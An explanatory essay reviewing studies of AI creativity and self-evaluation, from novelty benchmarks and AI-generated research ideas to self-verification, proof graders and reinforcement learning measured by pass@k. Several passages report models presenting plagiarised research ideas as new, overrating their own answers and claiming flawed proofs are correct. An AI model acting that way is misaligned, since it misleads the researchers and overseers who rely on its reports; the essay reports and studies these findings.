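Sutton argues that nobody can check how original a bedtime story is, and the same is true of most real text. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using small tasks designed so that a program can check everything about the output, including its originality.

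One of them has five parents with 500 children each, all represented by arbitrary symbols. Each training example lists two children followed by the parent they share. A model has to produce more such lists without being told which children belong to which parent. An output is valid if both children belong to the listed parent, and original if it does not appear in the training data. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, original and different from each other.

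In the paper's illustration of its scoring, three of eight outputs are invalid, two copy the training data and one repeats another output. The remaining two count, for a score of 0.25. If Sutton's joke were right, the score would always be zero, because every output would be either novel but not good, like the invalid ones, or good but not novel, like the copies.

There are about 1.25 million valid lists, and the largest model was trained on 50,000 examples. Someone who had worked out the families could therefore score about 96 per cent by picking valid lists at random.

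The task imitates wordplay. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the punchline comes last, but the writer needed it in mind before choosing shoes and spies. The parent in the task plays the role of the punchline. During ordinary next-token training, however, the model predicts the parent after seeing both children, so it only has to learn to look up the parent they share and gets no practice in choosing a parent first. To produce the second child, it must learn directly which children can follow which, and there are about 1.25 million such pairs. A model that planned ahead would need to learn only 2,500 links between parents and children.

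Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training. In one, the model predicts all the tokens at once without seeing the earlier ones. The other trains a diffusion model for text, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in over many steps. On this task and another that involves finding connections, predicting all the tokens at once raised the score of Google's Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, nearly fivefold, but it helped small models little or not at all. Diffusion also gave up to fivefold gains over a next-token model of similar size. In almost every comparison, the next-token models lost most of their points by copying the training data.

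All three methods are supervised learning, and none has an evaluator at runtime. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in next-token prediction that imitation in general does not necessarily share. Sutton does not distinguish between the three methods in his argument.

The experiment also complicates Sutton's account of where novelty comes from. The researchers put a string of random letters before each training example, then gave the trained model new strings and had it always choose the most likely next token. It produced varied, original and valid lists even though nothing after the opening letters was random. For Gemma, this worked better than raising the temperature. Without the letters, raising the temperature gave almost no original output because the model kept producing the same thing. The researchers say they don't fully understand why the method works. The letters may settle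 the plan at the start, so that the model doesn't have to keep several partial plans going at once.

Some of the results favour Sutton. In a smaller next-token model, the score rose for the first 10,000 training steps and then fell as further imitation training made the model copy its examples more. The researchers reported results from around the point where each model scored best, so an evaluator outside the model had some influence on when training stopped.

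The tasks are also tiny, and they again measure novelty as new combinations that obey a known rule. Nagarajan and colleagues do not study "transformative" creativity, the philosopher Margaret Boden's term for changing the rules themselves. They expect the gap between the training methods to shrink with enough data. On a more realistic task, summarizing news articles, training large models to predict several tokens at once increased variety only slightly.

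### Experts rate research ideas without knowing the source

Research ideas are a more natural test, but someone has to judge them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal, and 79 experts reviewed these together with proposals by an AI system. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as safety and mathematics. Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers could not recognize the source from the writing.

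The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024. For each topic, it retrieved relevant papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and compared the remaining ideas in pairs to find the best. The system was therefore not pure generative AI, because its model had received further training after the base stage and was also used to evaluate the ideas.

On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three kinds of test. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall scores were almost the same.

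The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best work. Most thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56 per cent of the time, while guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement.

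For a third group of proposals, one of the researchers chose the best AI ideas by hand. These scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for those the system chose from the same pool. The difference is a small illustration of the missing-evaluator argument, but the study was not designed to test it, and the researcher knew that all the ideas came from AI.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct by an automatic measure of similarity. This weakens the usual case for generating huge numbers of candidates, which assumes that each is a new attempt. If one distinct idea in 1,000 were excellent, 4,000 independent attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. With 200, the chance would be about 18 per cent, and a better evaluator would not raise it.

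### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

To test whether the ideas worked, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI system had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

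| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance when each idea is counted once. The results support the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they turned out worse than the human ideas.

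The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be. Afterwards, they could see that some methods hardly improved on simple alternatives, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs. The AI system also tended to propose expensive studies with human participants. The researchers replaced these with automatic checks in six projects, but leaving those projects out did not change the result.

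This result is weaker support than it seems for the half of Sutton's joke in which the novel parts are not good. The human ideas scored only 3.97 out of 10 overall, and it would be strange to conclude from that score that people cannot make discoveries. Not all the AI ideas were poor, either. Si and colleagues present eight randomly chosen projects, and four of the five that began with AI ideas scored at least as high overall as the average human project.

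Experts could learn little about how a project would turn out by reading its proposal, since scores before and after the project were only weakly related in most cases. The useful way to evaluate an idea in this field was to run the experiment, which took about 100 hours per idea. At that rate, testing even the 200 distinct ideas on one topic would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's full-time work.

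### How many of the ideas were already published

The drop in the novelty score is odd, because carrying out an idea does not make it less novel. Perhaps reviewers had been impressed by how the proposals sounded. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested a related suspicion by asking 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarized and to look for the originals.

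The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals written with the same AI system, four were examples that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist. The experts scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, 4 if it combined large parts of two or three papers without credit, and 1 if it was entirely original. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied. These researchers confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent. The figure rises to 36 per cent if it includes cases where the researchers could not be reached. Only two documents scored 1.

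One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a method for estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are. It followed a 2023 paper step by step but in different words, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Neither the earlier reviewers nor the system's own plagiarism check caught this. The check rejected only about 1 per cent of proposals.

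People who are told to expect plagiarism will find more of it, and in four cases researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by at least two points. A bigger problem is that Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers also reinvent existing work, and without knowing how often, one can't tell how much of the 24 per cent is specific to AI. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and could easily have missed sources, so the true rate may be higher.

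### Can the same idea be both?

These studies each seem to support one half of the joke. Si and colleagues found in their follow-up that ideas that seemed novel often disappointed, and Gupta and Pruthi found that many were old. Neither finding establishes that the good ideas and the novel ideas are never the same ones. If a quarter of the proposals are copies and most of the rest fail, some may still be original and work. To find out, researchers would have to search for earlier versions of each idea, carry it out, and count how many ideas were both original and successful.

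The closest available evidence comes from the first set of reviews. Across all the human and AI proposals, reviewers tended to expect the ones they considered more novel to be more effective too, with a moderate correlation of 0.36. If the joke were right, we would expect a negative correlation. But the reviewers made these predictions before anyone had tried the ideas, and they couldn't always recognize a copy, so this is weak evidence either way.

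The studies of research ideas also provide little evidence about the qualified claim, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned from human preferences as well. This training probably made the proposals clearer and more persuasive. It may also have made them more alike, because the model had learned to favour the kinds of answer that people rate highly. A base model, given a few sample proposals to continue, might produce more varied proposals but also more nonsensical ones.

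Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, and current models are far more capable, so its rates of copying and failure may not apply to them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models produce with the range found in papers by people. The range matters because a model's ideas could each score well even if it kept returning to the same few.

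## Experiments on whether models can judge their own output

In the study of research ideas, the AI system was worse than a person at judging its own proposals. Sutton goes further and says that a generator trained by supervised learning has "no way at runtime to evaluate what it generates". If he is right, a base model choosing among its own answers would do no better than picking at random.

Researchers can get a language model to judge output in three ways. They can read the probability the model assigned to its own output, which takes no further training. They can prompt the model to grade a finished answer or look for mistakes in it. Or they can train a model on graded answers until its grades match the graders', which makes it a verifier. A base model can supply probabilities, and it can supply critiques if the prompt includes a few examples. A trained verifier has usually had feedback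 on its judgments, so Sutton can count it among the "augmented" models he exempts. Most chatbots are also exempt because of their later training, so only experiments on base models test his premise directly.

### Why checking can be easier than generating

Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking once at each row, column and block, whereas solving one may take many false starts. Language models have a further advantage when checking, because a verdict can be a single word, while a long answer gives them many chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each token of a proof right 99.9 per cent of the time, a proof of 1,000 tokens has only about a 37 per cent chance of being free of mistakes.

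Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this computational advantage from a factual one and an aesthetic one. People can often recognize a name they could not recall, and recognize great prose they could not write. To study facts, the researchers trained eight open models on invented ones, such as the name of a cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could give the right answer themselves. The training text contained only statements of the facts, with no false statements marked as false, so imitation was enough to teach this much discrimination. (The models had already been through later training, so this was not a test of pure generative AI.)

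The advantage disappears when a model has read too little about a subject. It can then neither produce the answer nor recognize it, and the same is true of facts that nobody has discovered yet. Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions and continued the training. The models then gave the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new. An evaluator like this might approve both a theory and the one that replaced it.

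### What a base model's probabilities are worth

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by sampling many answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the largest group's share of the answers. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be.

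According to the researchers, models are calibrated because overconfidence raises the training penalty. If a model gives 70 per cent confidence to answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence in all such cases would reduce the penalty, and training is likely to make such a simple correction. But this works only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, which answer it will reach. The calibration broke down when the models reasoned step by step. Hard problems usually need such reasoning, so a model's confidence is least dependable on them, even though a discovery would especially need it there.

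A model can also be well calibrated without being able to rank answers. On questions with four options, a model that gave every option a 25 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but would never favour the right one. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six base models whether each option in a multiple-choice test was correct. They reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Always answering 25 per cent would score 0.1875. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights scored 0.099, so it could tell right options from wrong ones. Google's two Gemma 3 base models were well calibrated but scored 0.180 and 0.188, about the same as always answering 25 per cent.

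The test supplied those options. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) instead had base models select among their own answers, with no verifier and no extra training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature does something similar one word at a time, but the results can differ. Suppose the opening word "Let" leads to one answer with probability 0.4, while "Since" leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probability of each word makes "Since" more likely, by 0.36 to 0.16, but squaring the probability of each whole answer makes "Let" more likely, by 0.16 to 0.12, because it leads to the single most likely answer.

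Their program revises drafts, because no program could list every possible answer. It cuts a draft at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and compares the likelihoods of the two versions, adjusting for how readily the model produces each. It tends to keep the likelier one. The table shows the share of problems that one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved with a single final answer.

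| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling has variation, evaluation and selective retention, and it almost matched reinforcement learning on mathematics. The revising program, which Sutton could call an augmentation, contains no knowledge of mathematics, so the evaluation comes entirely from weights trained by imitation. Answer keys had a small influence, because Karan and Du chose the fourth power after comparing several on the mathematics problems, though any power from two upwards worked about as well.

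The method depends on right answers being likelier than wrong ones, which is not always so. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved that if P is the chance of a right answer and α is the power, then

rate at which P changes as α rises = P × (1 − P) × (average log-probability of right answers − average log-probability of wrong answers).

If the wrong answers to a question are more likely on average than the right ones, raising the power makes the model worse at that question. As the power grows without limit, the model comes to always give its most likely answer, whether right or wrong. In a trial on 20 mathematics questions, the model needed a power of 16 to do its best on one question but answered another perfectly at a power of 2.

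Power sampling has a serious limit for discovery. An answer that contradicts what most people have written will tend to have a low probability, and power sampling would make it even less likely to be sampled, just as a low temperature would for a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

### Base models asked to check their own answers

The most systematic measurements of self-checking come from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and then score each of its own answers. They kept the answers with the best scores and defined the generation-verification gap as

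accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

A model that scored its answers at random would have a gap of zero. All the main experiments used base models, so they test Sutton's premise almost exactly as he stated it.

On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every method of scoring, while medium and large models generally had positive ones. With the more reliable methods, self-checking removed a steadily larger share of the remaining errors as the computing power used in training increased. But the improvements were modest. For the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, one method of checking added 2 to 3 percentage points, and keeping only answers that passed three different checks added 3.65.

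The gain was larger for sudoku. On four-by-four puzzles, the same model solved 8.8 per cent, and selecting answers by its own scores raised this to about 26 per cent. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, even though checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data included many examples of checking mathematics but not of checking sudoku. On trivia questions, every gain was below one percentage point. Davidson and colleagues' later experiment suggests why, since models are better at recognising facts than recalling them only when they have partly learned those facts.

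These results refute the premise as Sutton worded it, because a large enough base model can rank its own candidates better than chance, at least on familiar kinds of problem. However, the prompts contained four worked examples, so a person had shown the models what checking looks like.

The ranking is weak, though. In the sudoku experiment, self-checking multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 3.6. If one candidate in 1,000 were good, an evaluator of that strength would leave a pool in which about one in 280 was good. Even the lenient evaluator in the earlier arithmetic did much better.

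More capable models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a fixed checker helped less as the model it checked became more capable. The models scored their own output generously, most often giving it 10 out of 10.

The researchers then trained some models on the answers that had passed the models' own checks, and repeated the process. After two or three rounds, the gap had shrunk almost to zero. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but with many attempts at each problem, they found a correct answer to fewer problems. Song and colleagues suggest that the models discarded rare correct answers because they could not verify them. If so, self-evaluation removed the outputs that Sutton says a discoverer has to recognize.

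### Self-correction in chatbots

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence on whether chatbots can judge their own output was negative. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly on mathematics, but it fell from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent on multiple-choice questions about common sense, because the model often replaced right answers with wrong ones that also looked relevant.

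Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so correct answers were never changed. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose to 84.3 per cent. Without it, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep each answer, and it did so poorly.

But the same study contains a result that counts against Sutton. When the researchers sampled nine answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and took the most common one, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent. Agreement among the model's answers was evidence of which were right, even though the model did not use that evidence when it critiqued them.

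Models have improved a lot since 2023, so those figures are out of date, but the tendency to overrate their own answers has lasted longer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed chatbots the same answers both as the model's own earlier reply and as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

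The base versions of these models were better calibrated than the chatbots in nearly every comparison. *BaseCal* (2026) extends this finding to questions with free-form answers and, as a remedy, has the base model score the further-trained model's answers. These results fit awkwardly with Sutton's classification, because the later training that qualifies a model as "augmented" often made it worse at judging its own answers than the base version, which was trained purely by imitation.

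Whether self-critique helps also depends on the kind of mistake. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. On difficult science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 0.886 when asked whether its answers were correct, compared with 0.555 for a simple measure of each answer's likelihood. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, asking the Qwen model gave only 0.667. TinyLlama, a much smaller model, scored 0.363 on these questions, which is worse than guessing.

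Phalod warns that comparing two tests cannot isolate the cause. Still, we would expect this pattern if a misconception that produces a wrong answer also leads the model to approve it. A slip in reasoning is easier to catch, because the model may not repeat it when checking the answer.

Learning to solve problems does not necessarily make a model better at checking solutions. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems barely changed a small model's accuracy at judging solutions, which was 46 per cent after training. Training the same model only to judge its own solutions raised that accuracy to 62 per cent, and improved its problem-solving slightly more than training it to solve problems did. For a larger model, with 7 billion weights, the two kinds of training improved judging by nearly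 the same amount, so the difference may fade as models grow.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the trained verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the clearest case of a model that learned to judge its own difficult work (Shao, Luo et al., 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek built it to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding a model for correct final answers is not enough to teach it to do this, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and many proofs have no final number. The team found that before a model was trained to judge its own work, it tended to claim that a proof it had written was correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

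The team first trained the verifier. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound but with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed, and the team rewarded the model for giving grades close to theirs. The model could still give a bad proof the right grade while inventing faults, so the team trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.

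Next, the team used the verifier to train a model that wrote proofs. After each proof, this model also had to grade its own work. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

A model that wrote a worthless proof could still earn 0.24 by accurately describing its faults, but would earn nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it found. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades entirely replaced human grades.

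For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each. It revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 assessments. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Human experts confirmed the results. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

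Sutton would presumably exempt DeepSeekMath-V2 from his claim, since it learned to judge proofs through reinforcement learning. It does show that the same weights can both generate and evaluate proofs, and that an evaluator can work in ordinary language without a fixed rule like the score in a game. But people who could recognize a good proof gave the first grades. Google DeepMind's Aletheia also writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. In a study of 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it solved four on its own, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

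### Judging without an answer key

New work is much harder to judge because there is no reference solution to compare it with. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model that graded proofs out of 7 without a reference solution gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. The researchers examined the 20 cases in which having the solution changed the grade most, and in 16 of them a polished presentation hid a fundamental error. This weakness matters when judging the output of language models, which write fluently even when they are wrong.

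*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested how well three models from early 2025 could grade olympiad proofs when given a marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem. Two of the models still inflated scores by up to 22 times. The third, made by OpenAI, was much more accurate but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. Months later, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) rated the best models as close to human level at deciding whether a proof was correct, but all except one of the models it tested were worse at judging their own proofs than proofs by others.

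Grading has remained difficult for models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had 20 models grade them. No model agreed with the human grades as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. The test is demanding because it requires the right number of points, not just a verdict of valid or invalid.

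A plain verdict from a strict judge may be enough for research. In *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects. The checker accepted 17, and specialists in each field then accepted all 17. This is impressive but not conclusive, because a checker that was wrong in one of every ten acceptances would still get 17 in a row right about one time in six.

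A strict judge may also reject good work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking program that failed in three runs to approve a valid proof. The proof relied on an assumption that specialists take for granted and leave unstated. Generating more candidates would not help if the judge rejected every proof that followed the field's conventions.

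Using a separate copy of a model as the judge often helps. *Viva La Vida* (2026) records a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked a problem as solved, and a Gemini verifier found fatal flaws in the proof. The system logged rejections from three verifiers, but one was only a failed connection to Anthropic's Claude, which the software had counted as a vote against the proof.

Separate copies of a model can still miss the same errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), by an economist who used AI agents to develop theory, warns that if the models proposing and checking a result both accept the same false lemma, the error will go undetected. Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who learned the subject separately. The same concern applies to the 64 checks in DeepSeekMath-V2, which all came from the same weights.

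Automatic checks avoid this problem where they exist. For some open questions, a program can test a proposed answer, such as a formula or an object with certain properties. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the great majority of open problems in mathematics call for a general proof. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated it into formal language, and otherwise experts have to read it. For one set of research problems, 30 referees reviewed just 39 submitted proofs.

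Outside mathematics and programming, someone usually has to devise a way to check answers, and language models may be worse at this than at judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) deals with models that write answer keys, marking schemes and software tests. A model has to recall every acceptable answer to write a complete answer key, but only has to recognize one when judging. If the model leaves out a correct answer, even a program that applies the key carefully will reject that answer every time. People make such mistakes too. In July 2026, two problems were removed from a benchmark of open mathematical questions because the programs written to check them could not reliably recognize a correct solution.

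## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Reinforcement learning gives the leading language models the evaluation and retention that Sutton says supervised learning lacks. If these are what was missing, the resulting models should find solutions that models trained only to imitate could not reach. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether they do.

### How a checked answer changes the model

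In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training program repeats a short cycle:

1. It gives the model a problem that a computer can mark, and the model writes several attempts, often eight or more.
2. A checking program marks each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program compares each mark with the average for the group.
4. It changes the weights so that attempts with above-average marks become more likely and the others less likely.

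In the most common version, the strength of the push on each attempt is

(its mark − the group's average mark) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, so a rarer success is reinforced more strongly.

Rewarding a final answer reinforces the whole attempt, including any useless or mistaken steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding final answers does not ensure that a model's written reasoning can be checked, or that it led to the answer.

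If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the push is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model most needs to learn something new. The table shows how quickly the chance of a reward disappears, assuming training returns to each problem 30 times.

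| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | Chance of a success in 30 rounds of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.02% |

Training is even less likely to strengthen a rare solution if the problem also has a common one. Suppose a model solves a problem by an ordinary method in 30 per cent of attempts and by an ingenious one in 1 of 10,000. The checker would reward both, but the ordinary method typically succeeds two or three times in a group of eight attempts, while the ingenious one appears in about 1 of 1,250 groups. Each reward for the ordinary method lowers the probability of everything else, so the ingenious one will probably become even rarer.

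### Base models given many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions by giving both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they drew n attempts, counted the c correct ones and calculated

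1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all n attempts).

If two of ten attempts are right, this gives 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.53 for k = 3. The trained model should stay ahead of the base model as k grows if training taught it to solve new problems, but the base model should catch up if training only made existing solutions more likely.

The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other groups had trained versions of these by reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but those comparisons started from models already trained to follow instructions.

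The trained models were clearly better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. The largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions. The smallest Qwen base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

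Longer training widened the gap. These are the results for one model on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The study by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2025. Its main finding, that base models consistently overtake trained ones, slightly overstates its results. When the team trained the same base model with six algorithms, three of the trained models scored very slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 on the problems in the table. On an easier set, all six did. It is safer to conclude that the trained models' lead of about 15 points at one attempt had disappeared by 256 attempts.

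### What pass@k can and cannot show

Lucky guesses become a serious problem at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses on each question would find the right answer to about 64 per cent of them.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the result. They removed the AIME problems that a model could easily guess, and the base model still caught up with the trained one. They also read the successful attempts at the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The base model also caught up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to succeed because an answer must pass a whole set of tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result, though it makes the exact figures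 for AIME less reliable.

A large k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, also makes it unclear what it means for a solution to be "in" a base model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. The useful test is whether it can solve a problem within a realistic number of attempts. Failing that test does not show that the model cannot solve the problem. After 256 failures in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

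Most importantly for Sutton's argument, pass@k assumes a perfect evaluator. It counts a problem as solved even when only the 200th attempt is right and the model could not have picked that attempt out. The study by Yue and colleagues shows that a base model can do about as well as a trained model if both have the same reliable checker and enough attempts. Someone with no checker who can use only one answer would still do far better with the trained model. Training has moved some of the evaluation from runtime into the weights, as Goldberg's objection would lead us to expect.

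Another comparison in the same paper might be less favorable to Sutton's view. A model trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model at every k tested. This supervised learning extended the model's range when reinforcement learning had not. But the new methods came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned partly by reinforcement learning. As with the copied computer program in Cziko's example, the model gained an ability that something else had already found.

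Yue and colleagues also suggest why reinforcement learning achieved so much more in Go. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, whereas a Qwen model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000. Trial and error from scratch would almost never produce a correct proof, so training has to start from a model that already produces sensible text. Attempts that differ greatly from its usual output are usually nonsense and receive no reward, which keeps the trained model close to the base model.

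### ProRL and the tasks where training stays ahead

In 2025 a team at the chip company NVIDIA argued that such results arose because the training was too short and covered subjects the base models already knew well. Its method, ProRL, trains a small model for much longer. It penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaces that copy with a newer one so that the model can keep changing.

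Four members of that team later contributed to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared ProRL with its starting model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. ProRL stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts shown. One was a version of graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours.

On a harder version of the same puzzle, ProRL answered 96 per cent of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model. Within 2,048 attempts, both models had solved every question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent of questions with one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent.

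Across more than 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Because rare successes depend on luck, some differences would appear even between two runs of the same model. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance probably means that training narrowed the range of questions the model can solve.

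On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3 per cent for the first version of ProRL. This result deserves less weight than the others from the test, because a program guessing at random would solve practically all of the problems in that many attempts. The starting model's answers were also more scattered, which gave it more chances to be right by accident.

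ProRL's starting model was also not a base model, because it had already been trained to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The comparison therefore shows what further reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on many good solutions, not what reinforcement learning adds to pure imitation.

### How training on easy problems could solve hard ones

Even if rewards are rare on hard problems, a model might learn the parts of a solution on easier problems and then combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this possibility to argue that reinforcement learning does create new abilities.

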